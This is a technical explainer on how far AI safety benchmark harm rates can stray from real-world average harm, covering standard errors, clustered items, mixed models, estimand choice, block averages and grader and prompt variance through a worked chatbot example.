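# Estimating average real-world harm from benchmark scores: sources of error beyond sampling variance

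## What a benchmark score and its error bar report

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a system's responses. Capability benchmarks count correct answers, and safety benchmarks count harmful outputs, such as working instructions for making a poison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmark results inform decisions about deploying and regulating AI systems. Using results this way treats a score on a few hundred prompts as evidence about a much larger body of real conversations. The quality of that evidence depends on how far the score is likely to be from the average harm in real use. When developers report a margin of error, it usually covers only the error due to which prompts happened to be included in the test.

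Some vocabulary is needed to say this precisely. An item is one test prompt or task. A grader, who may be a person or may be a second language model, reads each output and labels it harmful or not. The harm rate is the share of outputs that the grader labels harmful. Suppose a developer puts 500 items to a chatbot, takes one reply to each, and gets this result:

| Prompt group | Items | Harmful replies | Harm rate |
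|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Borderline | 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Adversarial | 100 | 25 | 25.0% |
| All | 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

Ordinary prompts are everyday requests. Borderline prompts touch on a dangerous subject, possibly for an innocent reason. Adversarial prompts are attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. The developer reports the overall figure, 7.6%, perhaps with "± 1.2" after it.

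### The standard error

A different 500 prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score over imagined repetitions of that draw. Current practice in computing it for language models goes back largely to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI developer Anthropic that brought over textbook formulas from the experimental sciences. Miller's starting point is a supposition: the items are a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of items, and the quantity of interest is the average score over that whole pool. Write $s_i$ for the score on item $i$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), $n$ for the number of items and $\bar{s}$ for the mean score. If the draws are independent, then

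$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}\;, \qquad \text{or, for yes/no scores,} \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}\,.$$

For the chatbot, the standard error is √(0.076 × 0.924 / 500) = 0.0119, or 1.2 percentage points. The mean of many independent draws follows a roughly normal distribution (the central limit theorem), so the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 5.3% to 9.9%.

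The "± 1.2" itself gives a narrower range than that interval, because one standard error either side of the score corresponds to only about 68% confidence. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) looked at recent charts from AI companies and found that almost all of those with error bars showed one standard error, often without a label saying so. A reader who mistakes such a bar for a 95% margin underestimates the uncertainty by roughly half.

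Spelled out, the interval from 5.3% to 9.9% means the following. Somebody draws 500 fresh prompts from the same imaginary pool, puts them to the same model under the same settings, has the same grader label the replies, and computes the interval again. Over many such repetitions about 95% of the intervals contain the harm rate that this grader would record over the entire pool. The 95% is a property of the procedure, and strictly it is not the probability that the true rate lies between 5.3% and 9.9%, though Arawjo thinks the distinction makes little practical difference. (The developer also fixed the 200/200/100 split in advance, so a purist would add up the variance within each group and get 1.1 points. Nothing here turns on the difference.)

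*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 7.0% selected their items purely by random sampling. Most builders wrote items by hand, reused older data sets or picked cases according to a rule. The error-bar formula still gives a number for such a benchmark, but that number refers to an imaginary pool of which the items would have been a fair sample, and nobody can identify that pool.

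### Items that come in families

Independence fails in a more tractable way when items arrive in groups. A reading test may ask fifteen questions about one passage, and a safety benchmark may dress one dangerous request in several jailbreaks, which are prompt formats meant to get round a model's refusals. If the model fails on one member of the family it will probably fail on the others, so each extra member adds less information than a fresh item would. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, long familiar in the social sciences. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the overall mean score. Then

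$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_{i<j} d_{i,c}\,d_{j,c}}\,.$$

The added sum runs over pairs of different items in the same cluster. A pair's contribution is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the mean and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula. If they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as a single observation. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H.

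When every cluster holds $V$ items and the scores within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, survey statisticians plan for the variance to grow by the design effect, $1+(V-1)\rho$, and the standard error by its square root. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of clustering on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants generated from each template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary interval was about as wide in both cases, so the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 99% to 51%.

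Suppose the chatbot's 500 prompts were 100 scenarios, each worded five ways. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu estimated for the maths templates, the standard error would be 2.4 points instead of 1.2, and the interval would run from 3.0% to 12.2%. With the correlation of 0.037 that he found among coding tasks from the same software repository, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and correcting for clustering would make little difference. The developer needs cluster labels to find out which of these a harm benchmark resembles, and also needs enough clusters. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the evaluated set, coverage recovered only to 85% with ten templates. With a single repository it did not recover at all, because one source gives no information about how much sources differ.

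### Several replies to the same item

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may draw a harmful reply on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Let $x_i$ be item $i$'s own long-run harm rate, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of a single reply around it, and $K$ the number of replies the developer takes per item. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

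Extra replies per item shrink the second term but not the first. In Miller's example, where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using two replies per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half. Adding more replies can never cut it by more than two thirds.

How much the chatbot's developer would gain from collecting more replies per prompt depends on how much the chance of harm varies between prompts, which single replies cannot reveal. If 38 of the prompts elicit harm every time and the other 462 never do, all the variance lies between prompts, and collecting ten replies to each leaves the standard error at 1.2 points. If every prompt has the same 7.6% chance of eliciting harm, ten replies to each reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. The truth presumably lies somewhere between. The developer should not pool five replies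 to each of the 500 prompts and treat them as a sample of 2,500, because that counts repeated replies to one prompt as independent draws and gives a standard error of 0.5 points in either case. Miller recommends averaging the replies within each prompt first, then applying the formula to those averages.

He also warns against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, just to get steadier scores. The model may behave differently at the new temperature, and the variance among replies may simply become variance among items. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the minimum variance that resampling could have reached.

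An interval computed only from reruns of the same items omits the error from the choice of items, which is often larger than the variation between runs. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions, estimated the standard error from its choice of questions at 0.15 on its scoring scale and the standard deviation between runs at 0.08.

### Small samples and low rates

The normal approximation is accurate only with many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it by simulation. They drew true success rates at random, generated thousands of artificial data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller sets. Clustered standard errors did not fix the problem when there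 was little data. Bootstrap intervals, which come from recomputing the score on random resamples of the data, also contained the true rate too rarely, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns of the same problem for samples under 100.

Bowyer and his co-authors decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, although their title includes the phrase "a few hundred datapoints". Miller had restricted his formula to evaluations with a large number of questions, so the two papers disagree less than Bowyer's title suggests. Still, Miller applies the formula in an illustrative table to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems.

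Two replacements are easy to compute. One is the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 1. The other is a Bayesian interval, read off a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + (harmful replies) and 1 + (harmless replies). For the chatbot's overall score the change is cosmetic, since Wilson gives 5.6% to 10.3% against the normal 5.3% to 9.9%. For the 200 ordinary prompts it is not. One harmful reply in 200 yields a normal interval from −0.5% to 1.5%, which includes impossible values, whereas Wilson gives 0.1% to 2.8%. The upper end nearly doubles, and it does so in the group that probably looks most like everyday traffic. (With no harmful replies at all, the normal interval shrinks to zero width, as if the developer had proved the harm impossible.)

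### How often evaluations report any interval

Most published evaluations do not include these refinements. The review by Bean and colleagues of conference papers from 2018 to 2024, still the broadest count, found that 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More recent surveys are narrower. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reports of results from evaluations of AI in hiring, and 21 gave only a point estimate. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audited early work on one new class of models and found that 12 of 27 papers gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their headline results. The share reporting neither uncertainty estimates nor statistical tests falls from 84% in the oldest survey to 44% in the newest, but the surveys' fields and criteria differ too much to call this a trend.

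Cost partly explains why some benchmarks report scores without error bars. *FlyAOC* (2026) notes that tests of agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, are expensive to run, and it lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld among the influential ones that gave point estimates without formal intervals. Reporting standards have begun to call for error bars. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers evaluations of chemical and biological risk, requires at least a confidence interval or standard error.

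### What the error bar leaves open

Everything above concerns variance, the scatter of a score around its centre, which shrinks as the sample grows. A score can also have bias, a displacement of the centre that larger samples don't reduce. Suppose the chatbot's grader is too strict and on balance adds 2 points to the harm rate. Statisticians measure total error as the square root of the sum of squared bias and variance, which with 500 items comes to 2.3 points. Paying for a hundred times as many labels, 50,000 in all, cuts the standard error to 0.12 points but the total error only to 2.0, because the score is now precise but still about 2 points too high.

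An obvious question about a score of 7.6% ± 1.2 is what score another grader would have given. High agreement between a model grader and human raters is less reassuring than it sounds, because Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive from raw model-grader scores is highest when agreement looks "almost perfect". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) states that its intervals capture variation across prompts or items, but not noise in the grader's labels or variation between training runs.

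The developer also tried only one wording of each request. Bean and colleagues note that language models respond to small changes in phrasing, so other wordings could have produced a different score.

The score also depends on the mix of prompts. Of the 7.6 points, ordinary prompts contribute 0.2, borderline prompts 2.4 and adversarial prompts 5.0. If the developer had written 100 ordinary, 200 borderline and 200 adversarial prompts instead, the same model with the same failure rate in each group would have scored 12.5%, well outside the interval. The developer chose the 40/40/20 mix, and the prompts that real users send need not match it.

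The score also applies to one combination of settings, such as the sampling temperature, the available tools and the limit on reply length. Readers often cannot tell what those settings were. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public records and found no temperature for 93.9% of them.

The grader also judges only the text of a reply. It counts a recipe for a poison as one harmful output whether the reader is a novelist or a poisoner, and whether or not the same recipe was easy to find online. The 7.6% is a rate of harmful outputs per reply, and converting it into an amount of injury requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

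## Defining the average harm to be estimated

Readers can use the chatbot's 7.6% to estimate different quantities. A developer checking whether an update made the chatbot worse may care only about these 500 prompts. A researcher may want the harm rate over all prompts of the same kind, or a measure of how prone the model is to give harmful replies. A regulator probably wants the average harm in some body of real use. Statisticians call the exact quantity to be estimated the estimand. These four estimands can have quite different values for the same model, and a margin of error that suits one may be much too narrow for another.

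### The mean on these items and the mean over the pool

Every item has a long-run harm rate, the share of replies to it that would be harmful over very many tries. The benchmark mean is the average of those rates over the 500 items in the test. In Miller's formula, these items are a sample from an imaginary pool, and the pool mean is the average rate over that pool.

Some evaluators deliberately estimate nothing beyond the benchmark mean. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing enterprise AI systems, treats its locked bank of tasks as a census, so the mean has no error from sampling tasks. The replies are partly random, but the protocol runs each configuration only once and does not estimate how much a second run would differ. It still resamples the tasks before ranking two systems, and ranks one above the other only if the interval for the difference excludes zero.

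The pool mean requires stronger assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) names two: the test data are independent of the model, which rules out training on them, and the items are independent draws from one distribution. Few benchmark builders sample their items at random, so the second assumption is usually made by convention.

### NIST AI 800-3

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built its February 2026 technical report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), around this distinction. The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in it. In a safety test, which measures harm rate instead of accuracy, these correspond to the benchmark mean and the pool mean.

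The same score can estimate both, but the errors differ. Miller's variance formula for several replies per item applies to the pool mean. The benchmark mean has only the part of that variance due to randomness in the replies. With $K$ replies to each of $n$ items, and variance $\sigma_i^2$ for a single reply to item $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n^2K}\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,.$$

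The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, whereas the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, the mean over the larger pool, keeps the part due to differences between items. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the ordinary formula therefore gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on a fixed benchmark even when there is too little evidence to show that they differ on the larger pool.

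Keller and colleagues also propose a different way of estimating generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model, which is standard in biostatistics and educational testing but rare in AI evaluation. A simple member of this family is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + b_i\;, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\tau^2)\,.$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The parameter $\theta_m$ is the model's latent capability, the random effect $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\tau$ is the spread of easiness across items. Evaluators can add terms as needed. For example, *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes/no questions about 200 research papers and fitted one fixed effect per model, one per question, and a random effect per paper. The method also works for safety tests, where $p$ becomes the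 probability of a harmful or biased answer. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fitted models with a random effect per prompt to results from benchmarks including SafetyBench.

The NIST team tested its approach on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model and the simpler methods gave similar point estimates. The simple average had the widest intervals, averaging repeated trials narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST notes that this last gain depends on the mixed model being well specified. The model assumes that $b_i$ is normally distributed, which would fit badly if most prompts in a harm benchmark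 never elicited harm while a handful always did.

Suppose the log-odds of harm vary across the chatbot's items with a standard deviation of 2. A mean of 7.6% then implies that the median item draws a harmful reply only 2.1% of the time, because a minority of items with high rates raises the mean. Anyone who converted $\theta$ directly into a percentage would report 2.1% and understate the pool mean by a factor of more than three. With ten replies to each of the 500 items, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points for the benchmark mean and 0.7 percentage points for the pool mean.

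The mixed model also separates variance between items from inconsistency on the same item. The NIST team compared two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, performance varied less between questions, but answers to the same question were less consistent. This difference matters a lot for harm when users can resend a request. If every prompt has a 7.6% chance of eliciting a harmful reply, a user who sends one request in ten fresh conversations has a 55% chance of getting at least one. If instead 7.6% of prompts always elicit harm and the rest never do, resending a request doesn't change the outcome.

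Estimated item difficulties can also expose problems in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. A developer could check in the same way whether its "adversarial" prompts are the ones that cause trouble.

All three of these benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how large the gain would be on a harm test. Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a third-party summary, lists when the NIST authors recommend mixed models, including when a benchmark is not very large and when many models are evaluated at once. A developer testing one chatbot can meet only the first of these two conditions.

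### A latent trait of the model

People who say that one model is "safer" than another are usually referring to a property of the model itself, which the test reveals. In the equation above, $\theta$ represents that property. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test.

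The simple mixed model assumes that a language model with a higher $\theta$ has better odds on every item. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) gives a counterexample. On a test of following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama 2 scores higher overall only if more than 53% of the questions are easy, so no single number for formatting ability describes both models. A single harm trait could fail in the same way if one chatbot refuses crude requests more reliably than another but complies with subtle ones more often.

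### From test items to real use

Even a precise estimate of the pool mean applies only to items like those in the benchmark. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average vocabulary similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The paper concludes that a test that finds no harm provides no information about deployment without an assumption linking the two. It also acknowledges that its comparison covers ordinary traffic. An adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from everyday use but still resemble what real attackers send.

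Developers sometimes create this gap deliberately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that a new version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company had selected cases likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The 9% failure rate is therefore a benchmark mean and does not estimate the block average, which here is the share of real conversations on the subject that ChatGPT mishandles.

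### Writing down the block average

A block is a defined body of use, such as all replies to users of one product in one month. Suppose it contains $N$ uses. Let $y_j$ be 1 if use $j$ is harmful and 0 if not, $v_j$ the severity of the harm, and $a_j$ the share of the total weight that use $j$ receives. The block average is

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,v_j\,y_j\;, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j = 1\,.$$

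When every $v_j = 1$ and every $a_j = 1/N$, this is the ordinary harm rate. Survey statisticians write averages and totals over any finite population as weighted sums of this sort, and they can compute them directly when they have complete records. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) treats PRISM, a data set of conversations with many language models, as the traffic of one deployed system. PRISM includes a satisfaction rating for each conversation, so the paper computes the true averages and can check estimates made from samples against them.

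**Unit.** The chatbot's developer has to decide whether a "use" is a reply, a conversation or a user. Take a small month of traffic with 200 users, 1,000 conversations and 5,000 replies, in which a few long conversations go badly wrong:

| Conversation length | Conversations | Replies | Harmful replies | Conversations with any harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 replies each) | 990 | 3,960 | 4 | 4 |
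| Long (104 replies each) | 10 | 1,040 | 96 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 8 |

The eight affected conversations belong to eight different users. The harm rate is 2.0% of replies, 0.8% of conversations or 4.0% of users. Grading one random reply from each of a random sample of conversations gives a fourth rate, 0.19% on average, because this method gives short and long conversations equal weight. All four figures are correct, but a remedy can change some and not others. A filter that stopped every harmful reply after the first in each conversation would cut the rate per reply from 2.0% to 0.16% and leave the rates per conversation and per user unchanged.

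The pattern in the table is plausible. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. However, the company later estimated that its newest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

Published figures also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are rates of distress among users rather than of harmful replies, but the same arithmetic applies. For suicidal thinking, it gave 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages. Those two figures are harder to compare because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

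A rule that counts a unit if at least one event occurs in it gives higher rates for larger units. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reports this effect for successes on the agent benchmark tau2-bench, where counting a task as solved if any of four attempts worked raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over single attempts.

**Period and population.** In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which degraded the replies. A single error rate for this fault would mean little without a unit, a period and a group of users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the fault misrouted 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.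 The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The population that evaluators define may also differ from the one they can examine. Anthropic's privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which slowed the search for the fault. A harm rate computed from reported conversations would describe only those conversations. For this reason, Binette and Reiter count how data are handled as part of the estimand, alongside the population, the metric and the method of averaging. In an earlier project to group patent records by inventor, Binette had annotators correct the system's output. He and Reiter say the resulting score measured how far the output was from a copy in which annotators had fixed only the fairly obvious errors.

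**Severity.** Setting every $v_j$ to 1 counts an insult and a usable poison recipe as equally harmful. Suppose 96 of the month's 100 harmful replies were insults with severity 1 and four were recipes with severity 100. The average would be about 0.1 severity units per reply, and the four recipes would account for 81% of it. These weights are invented, and defensible ones require data on the consequences of harmful outputs. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, since different weights could reverse a comparison between two models.

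### A parameter and a realised average

If the block is October's traffic, $B$ describes what happened in October. We can also treat October as one outcome of a process, made up of the model, its users and chance, with a long-run harm rate $\mu$. $B$ will differ somewhat from $\mu$, just as ten tosses of a fair coin may produce six heads.

Let $\hat m$ be an estimate from graded replies. The variance of its error as an estimate of $\mu$ is just $\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)$, because $\mu$ is a constant. The block average varies too, so the variance of the error is

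$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat m - B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat m) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat m, B)\,.$$

Suppose the developer grades a random $n$ of October's $N$ replies, and the replies are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Then $\mathrm{Var}(\hat m)=\sigma^2/n$ and $\mathrm{Var}(B)=\sigma^2/N$. The covariance is also $\sigma^2/N$, because the graded replies are part of the block. Substituting gives

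$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat m - B) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \frac{\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right).$$

The factor in brackets is the finite population correction. If the developer grades every reply, this factor is zero and October's average has no sampling error, though errors by the grader remain. Not every standard method has this property. *Estimating Abundance from Counts in Large Data Sets of Irregularly-Spaced Plots* (2014) notes that the traditional version of block kriging, a geostatistical technique for predicting the average over an area, gives a positive variance even when the sample includes every plot.

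Even after all of October's replies are graded, $\mu$ remains uncertain. The variance of $\hat m$ around $\mu$ is still $\sigma^2/N$, which gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points for 10,000 replies and a 1% harm rate. In general, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty about $\mu$ to observing only some of the population, and the rest to the population itself being a sample from something larger.

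Now let the block be November, which hasn't happened yet. If November's replies are independent of October's, the covariance is zero and the variance of the error is $\sigma^2/n + \sigma^2/N'$, where $N'$ is the number of replies in November. The second term is November's own variation. It looks negligible for a popular product, but only because the formula assumes independent replies. If pairs of replies within the month have an average correlation $\rho$, the whole month is one cluster, and the design effect gives

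$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N'}\bigl(1+(N'-1)\rho\bigr)\,,$$

which levels off at $\rho\sigma^2$ however large $N'$ becomes. For a million replies at a 1% harm rate, the standard deviation of the block average is 0.01 points under independence and 0.1 points with a correlation of just 0.0001. A hundred times as much traffic would barely reduce the second figure.

Correlations of this sort arise whenever one event affects many uses, such as a new jailbreak spreading on social media or a server developing a fault. Anthropic explains that its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. If the developer changes the model in November, or different people start using it, $\mu$ changes, and none of these formulas covers the resulting error.

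### Matching the quantity to the decision

| Question to decide | Quantity needed | Main sources of error, apart from grading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the update make the chatbot worse on our test suite? | Benchmark mean | Randomness of replies |
| Which model does better on prompts like these? | Pool mean | Randomness of replies; choice of items |
| How do models compare that took different tests? | Latent trait | The above, and the form of the statistical model |
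| Did the product exceed a harm limit in October? | October's block average | Ungraded part of October's traffic |
| Does the process behind the product meet a limit on its long-run harm rate? | Parameter $\mu$ | Choice of graded replies; chance events in October |
| How many harmful cases should the response team expect in November? | November's block average | Uncertainty about $\mu$; November's own variation |

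Results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, show why the choice of row matters. Huang looked at two leading entries with success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%. The ranking is true for these tasks, since the leader solved two more of them. To support a claim of general superiority, Huang asks for an interval that excludes zero and a gap of at least 2 points. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, 39 failed that test because the estimates were too imprecise, and five passed. When he widened the intervals to account for making 45 comparisons at once, none passed.

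Before a release, a developer has no real traffic from the new model to grade. The release decision depends on a future block average, but the available evidence is usually a benchmark mean. To estimate the block average from the benchmark mean, the developer has to specify how test items relate to real requests and add the variation of a month that nobody has observed.

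## Measuring the variance from graders, prompts and test set-up

The chatbot's score of 7.6% ± 1.2 came from one grader, one wording of each request and one set of settings, and the error bar doesn't include the variation from any of these choices. NIST acknowledges in its January 2026 draft guide to automated benchmarks that this is common. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from Princeton researchers, quotes the guide's warning that an analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format".

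A developer can measure the variance from graders, prompts and test set-up by deliberately varying them. The standard method is generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, where a pupil's mark depends partly on who marked the essay and which question came up. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking by language models, describes how the method first divides the variance of scores among raters, tasks and occasions, then projects how reliable other designs would be.

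### From a pilot to a variance formula

The first step is a small pilot that crosses the factors, so that every grader labels every item in every set-up. Without crossing, a grader's high harm ratings could be due to strictness or to having received the adversarial prompts, and the data would not show which.

Suppose the chatbot's developer collects one reply to each of 200 items and has three graders label them all. The graders flag 11, 15 and 20 replies, giving harm rates of 5.5%, 7.5% and 10.0%, with a variance of 5.1 squared percentage points. Even equally strict graders would differ a little, because they disagree haphazardly about particular replies and 200 items do not fully average this out. If this haphazard disagreement contributes 1.0 to the variance, the remaining 4.1 is the variance component for graders. Its square root is about 2, so a typical grader's harm rate is about 2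 percentage points from the average grader's.

The subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance estimate, which means that the design could not separate the factor's effect from noise. The factor may still matter. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), a study of prompts designed to elicit models' preferences, sets negative components to zero and reports which ones they are.

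Repeating the pilot in several set-ups gives the other components. Let the final test use $n$ items, $G$ graders and $S$ set-ups, fully crossed, with one reply per item in each set-up. Leaving out a possible grader-by-set-up term, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{is}^2}{nS} + \frac{\sigma_{ig}^2}{nG} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nGS} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}\,.$$

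The components $\sigma_i^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances due to items, graders and set-ups. The interaction $\sigma_{ig}^2$ is large when graders disagree about which replies are harmful, even if they flag equally many. Similarly, $\sigma_{is}^2$ is large when set-ups differ in which items produce harmful replies, even if they produce equally many. It also includes the random variation from sampling only one reply per item in each set-up. The remaining variance is $\sigma_e^2$. Adding items shrinks every term except those for $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$.

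The variance components below are invented, but they sum to the variance of a yes/no label at a 7.6% harm rate. The two right-hand columns assume one grader and one set-up.

| Source | Component (squared points) | Contribution with 500 items | Contribution with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Item-by-set-up, with luck of the reply | 150 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Item-by-grader | 120 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
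| Remainder | 77 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Graders | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Set-ups | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 702 | 6.39 | 5.14 |
| Standard error (points) | | 2.5 | 2.3 |

With 500 items, the standard error is 2.5 points, about twice the 1.2 that the developer reported, and the 95% interval widens to roughly 2.6% to 12.6%. Using ten times as many items would reduce the standard error only slightly. Graders and set-ups together account for 0.7% of the variance among single labels but 78% of the variance of the score, so a small percentage in a published variance table doesn't show that a factor has little effect on the score's error.

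The second step, the decision study, is to put other values of $n$, $G$ and $S$ into the formula. Using three graders instead of one would reduce the standard error on 500 items to 1.9 points.

When the aim is to tell things apart, researchers usually project a generalizability coefficient instead. This is the share of the variance in observed scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between the things compared. Hung presented 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, to language models in five prompt formats and tested whether a model ordered the outcomes the same way when the format changed. The coefficient with five formats was 0.348, so the ratio of real variance to error variance was 0.348/0.652, or 0.53. That ratio grows in proportion to the number of formats. A coefficient of 0.80 requires a ratio of 4, and therefore about 38 formats.

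### Random and fixed factors

The formula treats graders and set-ups as random factors. A factor is random if the levels tested represent a larger collection that the conclusion should cover, and fixed if only the levels tested matter. Treating the grader as fixed removes $\sigma_g^2$ and merges $\sigma_{ig}^2$ with the variance between items. If the developer also treats the set-up as fixed, the standard error returns to 1.2 points, so the original error bar is right for this grader in this set-up.

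Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on the quantity being estimated. The grader is fixed if a regulation defines harm as whatever a named grader flags. But if harm means what a competent reviewer would call harmful, the grader is one of many who could have been used, and the grader variance $\sigma_g^2$ belongs in the error. The temperature and tools of a released product are usually known, so the developer should test with those and treat them as fixed. Averaging over settings that no customer uses would move the estimate away from its target. Request wording is more clearly a random factor, since real users phrase the same request in many ways.

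Treating a factor as random also requires stating the population from which its levels were sampled. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three prompting styles as samples from a broader universe of common strategies. It therefore bases its argument on all the variance attributable to prompts, including interactions with the model, rather than on how those three styles performed. The argument still depends on the three being a reasonable sample of the strategies in use, and data from those three alone cannot show whether they are.

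### Total evaluation error

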